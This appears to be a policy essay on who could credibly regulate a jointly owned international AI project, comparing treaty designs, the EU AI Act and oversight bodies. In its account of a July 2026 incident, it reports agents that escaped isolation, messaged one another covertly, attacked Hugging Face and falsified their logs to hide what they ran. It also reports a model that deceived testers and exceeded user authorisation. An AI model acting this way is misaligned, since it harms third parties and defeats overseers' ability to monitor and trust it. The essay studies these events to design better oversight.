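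According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the participating states will pool their computing time in a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EDIC will be the shareholder of the EFAI laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

An EDIC resembles the consortium that runs the European Spallation Source in Sweden. The EU decision that created the form in 2022 gives an EDIC legal personality but no immunity, and leaves its disputes with outsiders to the courts of the country where it has its seat. Judging by this legal form, EFAI's laboratory should be as easy to inspect, fine and sue as the company that runs the Institut Laue-Langevin's reactor, though the founders could still add special terms.

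The founders have not announced which sites will supply the computing time, so it is unclear which countries would be host states. The laboratory and its computers could be in different countries, and researchers can use the computers from anywhere. A host state has less reason to take charge than France has at ITER, because a dangerous model does not threaten people nearby more than anyone else.

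The EU has other joint AI plans, but they do not create a joint developer. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven large computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Nineteen member states have also designed a common AI project, but under it governments pay state aid to the participants, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. The participants would presumably stay under ordinary national and EU law.

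### The European "CERN for AI"

The more ambitious European proposal is named after CERN. In her political guidelines, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, worked out what this might involve. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, for about 3,000 staff and 200,000 of Nvidia's paired chips on one to five campuses. By comparison, EFAI's 100 million chip-hours a year would keep only about 11,400 single chips running continuously.

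The first report left the legal form for later. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) recommends a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up under its own treaty to run a research programme. CERN, by contrast, has its own treaty and belongs to its member states. Existing Joint Undertakings, such as the one that buys Europe's public supercomputers, have the EU's privileges and immunities. If the AI project had them too, national inspectors would need its consent to enter, but the EU's courts could hear claims against it, as they can against the Joint Research Centre.

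Representatives of the member governments would control the project. They would have the power to appoint and replace its director, and would approve major decisions to build or release larger models. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a Commission representative might break ties. Two boards of outside experts would advise the governments, audit the project and publish some of their findings. However, Petropoulos and colleagues write that the governments' board would operate "without formal external oversight".

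The expert boards would provide a limited check. The safety board would help write the project's safety framework, share responsibility for making staff follow it, and audit whether they did, so it would be auditing its own work. It could recommend against releasing a model, but the governments that had paid for the model would decide.

Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, but a Joint Undertaking is an EU body, so all three would have to accept the EU's courts as the final authority on the project. In a separate paper on RAISE, the EU's planned initiative for AI in science, the Centre for Future Generations also suggests a Joint Undertaking, to keep RAISE outside the Commission's structure.

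### Immunity as a strength

Chatham House, a London research institute, examined the idea of an international laboratory for AI safety research that would probably not control the most capable models. It counts CERN's privileges and immunities as an advantage because, together with direct government funding, they give the organisation more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. It also values CERN's voting rules, which give each member state one vote and stop any state from abusing its position.

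Chatham House adds that such a body would not replace national regulation. It does not discuss whether national regulation would bind the body itself, and the immunity it praises makes that doubtful. This may be a minor problem for a laboratory that only studies other developers' models, but it would be serious for one that trained the world's most capable systems, because the immunity would keep out safety inspectors along with other outsiders. Chatham House also suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency might be a better model for governing AI, though the agency's inspectors check facilities that other people run.

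Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a joint project to build the most capable systems. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a coalition of companies and countries that would first make its chips and data centres secure, then agree on a safety plan, and only then develop AI well beyond human ability. He lists the project's legal status among the questions his definition leaves open. It could be a government agency or a government-funded non-profit.

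His main safeguards are internal. Staff would have strong whistleblower protections, and a leader responsible for deception could lose the job. He suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly attack the project's defences to find weaknesses, but acknowledges the danger that a national security agency could capture the project. He also admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", meaning that nobody has worked it out in enough detail for governments to adopt it.

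### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite network, is a better model for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than CERN, because people will mostly use AGI commercially. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a plan with a draft treaty in plain English. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

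The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found an intergovernmental organisation, which would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AI. Members would need its approval to train any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

The United States would have most of the control. It would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty does not. The organisation would sell 23% of the equity in stages, and companies that bought some would get no votes. If only equity held by countries counted,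 and no country had yet bought any of the 23%, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then take major decisions alone.

By contrast, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These are the strongest powers to stop the project in any of the proposals. A kill switch would work without anyone's cooperation, whereas France's power to suspend ITER depends on ITER obeying an order.

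But the people holding the switches would also own the project and share its profits, which would give them reasons not to use the switches. The switches would also have to keep working if the United States tried to disable them on its own soil. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights. It has no clause on immunity, the law of the host state or an outside regulator, although treaties for international organisations normally cover immunity.

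Existing law would fill some of the gap, because an AI company working under contract would probably not share the organisation's immunity, just as construction firms at ITER do not share ITER's. Officials could therefore inspect the company and prosecute its staff, unless the founding treaty protected them. Because the company would do the training, this might give the United States more practical control than its votes would.

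In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. They left out the politics and the detailed rules needed to enforce the ban. A monopoly would make outside regulation more important, because no rival developer would have the expertise to challenge the consortium's safety claims.

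Of these plans, only EFAI has governments and money behind it. Von der Leyen's call made the European CERN for AI part of official debate, but not at the scale that the Centre for Future Generations wanted. In an open letter in November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists were still asking for jointly funded AI institutes, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Brundage's plan, MAGIC and both Forethought papers are proposals by researchers. Forethought's 2026 paper presents its plan as work in progress that its author does not expect to pursue further.

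### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would cover most joint projects that released a general-purpose model in Europe. Its main duties fall on the "provider", which can be a company, a public authority or any other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. Under Forethought's plan, the international organisation would be the provider, rather than the company it hired, if the model carried the organisation's name.

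The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. EFAI could cross this threshold despite its modest size. A training run using a tenth of its chip-hours for one year would be enough if each chip performed 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for hardware of the early 2020s. EFAI would also need to group enough chips in one place, and Libnanews notes that this is still uncertain.

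Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a non-profit laboratory with little revenue would be €15 million. France has less power over ITER, which it cannot fine without a waiver.

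Most of the gaps come before a model reaches the market. The Act does not cover research, testing or development at that stage, nor models that exist solely for scientific research. A joint laboratory could argue that all its work was research until it offered a model for general use, when it would lose the research exclusion. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

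The Act would be even harder to apply to a project that never sold its models. It treats a model as being on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A treaty organisation could claim that giving its models only to its member governments was not commercial. It could also keep a model for its own staff and use it to design the next one. The Act's preamble allows for purely internal use in some circumstances, but the limits of this allowance are uncertain. ITER's regulator, by contrast, has the most power before the machine runs.

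The Act also excludes AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, but only as far as they are used exclusively for those purposes. It would still apply to the civilian work of a project that served both hospitals and armies.

The EU AI Act excludes international organisations only when they use AI for police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, which implies that it covers them otherwise. But no provision in the Act removes their immunity. An organisation like CERN could therefore have duties under the Act that the Commission could not enforce, unless the organisation's founding treaty provided for enforcement. The Commission would still have one indirect tool, because companies that built products on the organisation's models would have no immunity and would have to comply with the Act themselves.

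### Who would regulate a project that the EU owned?

The Commission would probably regulate a project that it had helped to create. The EU's AI Act covers EU bodies that are providers, and makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, responsible for supervising them. The Supervisor can fine them up to €1.5 million for using AI in ways the Act prohibits, and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but does not settle which authority would be in charge if an EU body released such a model.

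The specific rule on models seems likely to prevail, because only the Commission has the powers and staff to evaluate them. The Commission would then supervise a Joint Undertaking that it funded and on whose board it might hold the tie-breaking vote. The French space agency has a similar conflict of interest over launches from French Guiana. The Data Protection Supervisor would be more independent, but its fines would be trivial for a project costing €30 billion, and any fine would move money from one EU body to another.

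A member state can sue the Commission in the EU's courts for failing to act when the law requires it to. But the Commission has wide discretion over when to investigate, and a government that had invested in the project might not want to sue.

EFAI's position is somewhat better, because member states would own the consortium. But the Commission must approve the consortium, and has promised to speed up both approval and the allocation of computing time. Under the 2022 decision, the Commission attends a consortium's meetings without a vote, but it can veto decisions on activities that EU programmes fund. The Commission would therefore sponsor the laboratory while enforcing the AI Act against it.

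| Type of project | Settled in the Act | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Company owned by states, such as EFAI | It has a provider's duties if it releases a general-purpose model; the Commission can fine it | Its research label would not protect a model offered for general use |
| EU body, such as a Joint Undertaking | The Act covers EU bodies | The Commission, rather than the Data Protection Supervisor, would regulate its models |
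| Treaty organisation with immunity | Only police and judicial cooperation is excluded | It would have duties, but the Commission could not enforce them without its consent |
| Project that keeps its models to itself | Development before release is excluded | Most of its work could escape the Act |

### The United States

A project in the United States would face less regulation. As of October 2026, no federal law required a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model. The main rules in force were California's, which since January 2026 have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official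 the power to halt training.

California's law covers whoever trains a model or starts the training. Under Forethought's plan, that would probably be the contractor, which could then have duties in California while the organisation had duties in Europe. A publicly funded organisation that did its own training might have too little revenue for the stricter duties to apply.

The project would not automatically have immunity in the United States. A 1945 US law lets the president grant an international organisation the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments have, and protects its property from searches. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this means the immunity foreign governments have today, which has an exception for commercial activities connected with the United States. Someone harmed by an AI service the project sold there might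 therefore be able to sue. The project's founding treaty could prevent such lawsuits by granting fuller immunity.

A joint AI project might also require a US federal environmental review. In the Hawaii case against the Large Hadron Collider, the court found that American involvement was too small to trigger one, but that reasoning would not apply to a project in which the United States held most of the votes and hosted half the data centres. The review would examine environmental effects, such as those of power and water use, but would not give a regulator control over the AI.

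### Britain

Britain has no statute on the most capable AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement and has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. Existing regulators, such as the data protection authority, could act only within their own fields. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo certain deals that give someone control of an AI company, but it would not let them supervise how a project trained its models.

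An international organisation would get its immunities in Britain through an order under the International Organisations Act 1968, and Parliament would have to approve the order. Ministers could grant less than the maximum, or negotiate a treaty that requires the project to obey British safety law, as ITER must obey French law. At present that requirement would achieve little, because Britain has hardly any law on frontier AI.

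## Who could credibly regulate a joint AI project?

No existing body could credibly regulate a joint AI project. Governments can give a regulator strong powers by treaty, as ITER's members did, but few of their officials know how developers train the most capable models. Outside evaluators do know, but they work on terms that the developers set. The most promising design pairs a public regulator that can withhold consent with evaluators inside the project who give it evidence. Even this design would be hard to run if the host state owned much of the project.

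### Four tests of credibility

A regulator of a joint AI project is credible if it can inspect the work, understand it, stop it, and keep operating when its decisions anger the governments that own the project. It needs access to records that the operator would rather keep private, and enough expertise to recognise a weak safety argument without the operator's help. The governments can cut the regulator's budget, replace its officials or change the law it relies on.

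ITER's French regulator does reasonably well on all four tests, although it depends on ITER to report most problems. The six main candidates to regulate a joint AI project compare as follows.

| Candidate | See | Understand | Stop | Survive the owners' anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's regulator, which the project must obey by treaty | Good, if the treaty opens records as well as buildings | Weak at first | Strong | Depends on how much the host wants the project |
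| Host states that certify the project's own rules | What the project submits, plus agreed visits | Weak at first | Weak | Fair, if the project needs their permits |
| Panel of the members' regulators | Good | Better than any one member alone | Depends on the voting rule | Fair, as no single owner can dismiss it |
| International inspectorate | Good for chips, weaker for methods | Slow to build | Weak | Weak against a great power |
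| Project's own safety office | Best | Best | Fast, unless managers overrule it | Weak |
| Hired evaluators | What the contract allows | Strong | None | Weak, as the project can end the contract |

### The host state's regulator

ITER's arrangement is the best starting point because the AI project's owners would accept by treaty, before any dispute, that the regulator may refuse consent. ITER's members had already accepted this when the French regulator withheld consent in 2022.

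ITER's advance consent covers its premises but not its documents. An AI treaty would have to cover both, because almost everything worth inspecting at an AI laboratory is a document of some kind: the training data, the code, the logs of what a model did, and the model itself.

The host country would also need substantive law for the project to follow, and there is still little American or British law on training AI. Some developers now want more regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. This would be similar to how the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out a similar request from OpenAI,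 the developer of ChatGPT, for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

The main difficulty is that the host may be the project's largest owner, as the United States would be under Forethought's plan. An American regulator that refused consent would be blocking its own government's project. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that President Trump has already rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown.

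France also wanted ITER, and its regulator refused anyway. But the French regulator oversees many other nuclear sites, so its budget and reputation do not depend on ITER, and its commissioners cannot seek a second term. A new agency that oversaw only one project would lack that protection. The treaty could provide some of it by naming the regulator and fixing its funding and its officials' terms. The host could then weaken the regulator only by breaking its treaty with the other owners.

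### Certifying the project's own rules

Certification, as France and Switzerland practise it at CERN, has some appeal for AI because the developers know most and their methods change quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on safe training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and it already expected to revise them. A statute could not keep up with such changes, but a regulator that certified each new version might.

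However, certification requires a benchmark to compare the rules with. France and Switzerland had detailed radiation law long before they signed the Tripartite Agreement, but no country has comparable law on training AI. The hosts could use industry standards instead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But developers would then have written both the rules and the standard for judging them.

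If a joint AI project could start before the authorities were satisfied, as CERN can, it could train a model before anyone had certified its safety rules. CERN's host states influence it mainly through permits for waste and radioactive material, and the nearest equivalent to those materials for AI is chips. A host that controlled chip imports or the power supply could make the project take its objections seriously. But import controls would have less effect on a project that already had its chips, because it could go on training for years.

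### A panel of the members' regulators

Each member could instead send an official from its own regulator or AI institute to a panel that would give or refuse consent. This would pool scarce experts. In 2024 ten countries and the EU already belonged to a network of government bodies that test AI models, and seven of the nine founders in Forethought's plan were among them. Every owner would have someone it trusted on the panel, so owners could more easily believe that a refusal was about safety.

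Whether the panel worked would depend on its voting rule. If consent had to be unanimous, one member could hold up the project to win a concession on something else. If a decision to stop had to be unanimous, any one member could keep the project going. ITER's Council has this problem with waivers of immunity.

A rule that required fewer votes to start a pause than to extend it could avoid both problems. With nine members, for example, any three could pause a run for 30 days, and five could extend the pause. The United States would have one vote of the nine, however much of the equity it held. It might refuse to sign such a treaty, but a short pause would harm it much less than a permanent veto held by someone else.

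The officials would still work for governments that had paid for the project. A government could instruct its official to vote for speed, and nobody outside would know. Single fixed terms, published votes and a ban on instructions would help, as would a rule that the panel publish its experts' advice before it votes.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Several proposals would create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how one might develop. Governments would first require developers to notify them of training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, because a model's abilities are often unclear until it is trained. Later, developers would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run. An international agency would then check that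 countries' rules met a common standard, and countries that failed could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, also wants a joint project to do the training. The project would release its models under the agency's supervision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), which summarises a grant for his work.

The agency's inspectors could check physical hardware. Belfield describes a method of sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing, so the developer could keep its secrets.

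Unlike the other candidates, an inspectorate could also watch developers outside the project. Owners resist stopping mainly because they fear that a rival will overtake them. If inspectors could show that rivals had stopped too, or had never started, the owners would have less reason to overrule their own regulator.

But counting chips may miss much of the danger. Belfield assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to the Indian Express, METR was confident that this was not due to faster growth in the computing power used for training, so an inspector who checked only the chips would not have noticed the change.

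Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The IAEA can report a breach, but it cannot force a reactor to shut down. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and soon announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Limits on chip imports would be a harsher penalty, but the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips and are also the likely owners of a joint project, so they would be very unlikely to cut themselves off. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, so an inspectorate is more useful for checking facts than for giving consent.

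### The project's own safety office

A project's own staff can see a problem earlier than anyone outside it, and act on it faster. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that an internal office can do a lot but may act late.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown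 more deception in tests than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users authorised.

OpenAI's new guidelines would give its safety staff considerable power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how they work. The team that wants to train a model writes a safety argument, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, which is faster than an outside regulator could react.

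However, OpenAI's management appoints the people who hold these vetoes, and it can rewrite the guidelines. Management also has commercial reasons to continue. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has complained that it lost ground by pausing without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

A joint project could protect its safety office better than a company can. Its council could appoint the head of safety for a single fixed term and require a published vote to overrule the head's veto. But the council represents the owners, and if the owners believed they were in a race, they would put the same pressure on the safety office as a company's shareholders would.

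### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which itself evaluates models, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

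AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and let METR publish its findings without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed. Other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

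Access of this kind can produce uncomfortable findings. In a separate review that autumn, METR had already spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

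Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. A joint project would have the same serious reason for secrecy, which is a reason to have a regulator who can read the evidence the public will never see.

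OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

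Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

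METR takes donations and accepts no fees from the companies, which answers part of this objection but not the part about authority. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who need legal protection to speak freely.

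A treaty could remove most of these weaknesses. It could guarantee access, protect employees who talk to evaluators, and fund the evaluators' work from a fixed share of the project's budget. The evaluators would then supply expertise to a regulator with the power to refuse permission, as IRSN did for the French nuclear authority.

### The investigation of the July intrusion

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn after a serious incident. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back to answer their questions and give them more data.

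According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the program that marked their work operated.

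OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation. It chose the dates covered and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of its own systems and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said that the cuts it had not described were unimportant to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admitted that worry about deterring other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

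A regulator would face two further problems that METR encountered. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. Unlike a pipe weld, an AI system might alter its own inspection record, so a regulator would need logs that the model cannot reach.

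After the incident, METR said a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the law to compel access after sufficiently severe incidents, as it does for the American agency that investigates air crashes. ITER's treaty already has a similar rule, which lifts the annual limit on inspections when an anomaly is discovered.

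### Hold points for a training run

At each hold point, the regulator would use a safety case to decide whether to consent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. ITER's safety file has the same purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea from the use of AI systems to their development.

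OpenAI now wants such documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning continues. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining on a very large collection of text, the model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities add complexity.

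OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A joint project could also require outside consent. For example, the host state's regulator could decide whether a model advances, with advice from a panel drawn from the members and evidence collected by resident evaluators.

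| Hold point | Evidence due | Who consents | If consent was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts | Planned computing, forecast of the model's abilities, protection against theft, conditions for stopping | Regulator, after the panel's advice | The project can delete the model and lose money and time |
| The model first uses tools, in training or in tests | Safety case, written dissent, results of attempts to escape, proof that the model cannot alter the logs | Regulator | The project can return to an earlier saved copy, but cannot undo harm outside |
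| The model reaches a set level of ability | Evaluators' own measurements, proof that monitoring still catches misbehaviour | Resident evaluators, who refer doubts to the regulator | The project can return to an earlier saved copy |
| Staff start to use the model for real work | Tests for deception and for acting without permission, limits on access | Regulator, after the panel's advice | Hard to reverse, because its code may already be in other systems and in the next model |
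| A copy of the model leaves the secured site | Evidence on misuse, the recipient's security | Regulator and two-thirds of the members | Nobody can be sure of getting every copy back |

The last step is the most like welding at ITER, because once a copy of the weights is on someone else's computer, the project cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing its own copy. Earlier steps are easier to reverse than construction, since developers save copies of a model as they train it.

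But the first dangerous step is not the hardest to reverse. ITER must get consent for assembly years before any tritium arrives, so the French regulator can correct many mistakes while the machine is still harmless. An AI model becomes more dangerous as training proceeds, and the July agents did their damage before anyone had released them. They did it during a test, so a rule that covered only training would have missed them. The second hold point in the table therefore applies to both training and testing.

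That hold point might not have prevented the intrusion if the regulator had reviewed only documents. The regulator would have asked for proof that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, but a reviewer might easily have overlooked the package store, which METR understood was not designed to keep users apart. A team that tried to break out might have found this weakness. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, and a regulator should have its own evaluators run such tests.

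The third hold point needs a measure of ability. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each agreed threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They leave open who would enforce the thresholds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The regulator of a joint project could reduce these problems by testing every model in the same way on its own secret collection of texts, though it would still need other tests to measure reasoning.

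In all five cases, the project should treat the regulator's silence as refusal. At ITER, silence counts as agreement before the first hydrogen plasma, but that step uses no tritium and is safer than any step in the table. The project could fairly ask the regulator to answer by a deadline.

### Where the comparison with ITER breaks

A dangerous AI model could cause harm anywhere, so the host country would suffer only part of the harm from a bad decision, while gaining jobs, tax revenue and influence from the project. People in countries outside the project would suffer some of the harm but have no vote. The treaty could give those countries the right to see the regulator's findings and to claim compensation, but the project's owners would have little reason to offer either.

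The host may also have military reasons to want the model. A government that regarded it as a weapon, or as a defence against one, could classify the safety evidence and exclude other members' inspectors. This is less of a problem at ITER and CERN because their experiments offer the hosts little military advantage. A treaty could forbid military use, but the strongest members might then refuse to join.

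A regulator's power to stop a joint AI project would depend partly on protecting its models from theft, because a thief who copied a model could run it after the regulator had closed the project. ITER does not pose this problem, since a regulator that shuts it down knows that nobody is running the machine somewhere else. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set by RAND, an American research organisation, which means that none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

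Most of the people who could assess a model work for developers, or might soon. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. IRSN had its own research programme on fusion accidents, so it did not have to rely on ITER's. An AI regulator would need its own research programme too, with its own computers and salaries high enough to keep its staff. METR used $400,000 of credits in one short investigation, which gives some idea of the cost.

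The most obvious difference is time. The French regulator took almost a year to refuse consent for ITER's assembly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to the Indian Express, so a year-long review of the first would have ended months after the other two were finished. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise describes governments as wise but slow.

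Reviews could be much faster if evaluators read the evidence as the project produced it, so that the formal decision took only weeks. At least one developer has already accepted a delay of that length. InfoCom reports that Anthropic put off pretraining new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. Developers would find a longer delay harder to accept while rivals continued, which is one reason to want inspectors who can also check the rivals.

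### A small neutral host or a great power?

The regulator's refusals would be more credible coming from a small neutral country. Such a country would own little of the project and have less military use for the model, so the other members would have less reason to suspect its motives. Switzerland has played a similar part at CERN since the 1950s.

Switzerland might struggle to house the project, though. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, and all of Switzerland uses roughly 6.5 gigawatts on average. A small state would also find it harder to hire enough experts and protect the model from foreign intelligence services.

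The host could also lose the project. ITER's owners cannot move a half-built reactor out of Provence, but the owners of an AI project could copy the model to computers in another country and continue there. To prevent this, the treaty could adopt Forethought's proposal to divide the encrypted weights among the members. The host's refusal would then have some force even against larger states.

A great power hosting the project could supply the electricity, experts and security, but nobody could make it obey its own regulator or stop it from seizing the site. If the project were in the United States, the other members would need powers that did not depend on American officials, such as Forethought's kill switches, and would have to test them regularly.

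The members could also divide the work between a large country, which would host the computers, and a small one, whose regulator would hold part of the key to the weights. Each new stage of training would then need the regulator's cooperation. The large country could still seize the machines and start again with its own experts, but it would have to do so openly and without the regulator's part of the key.
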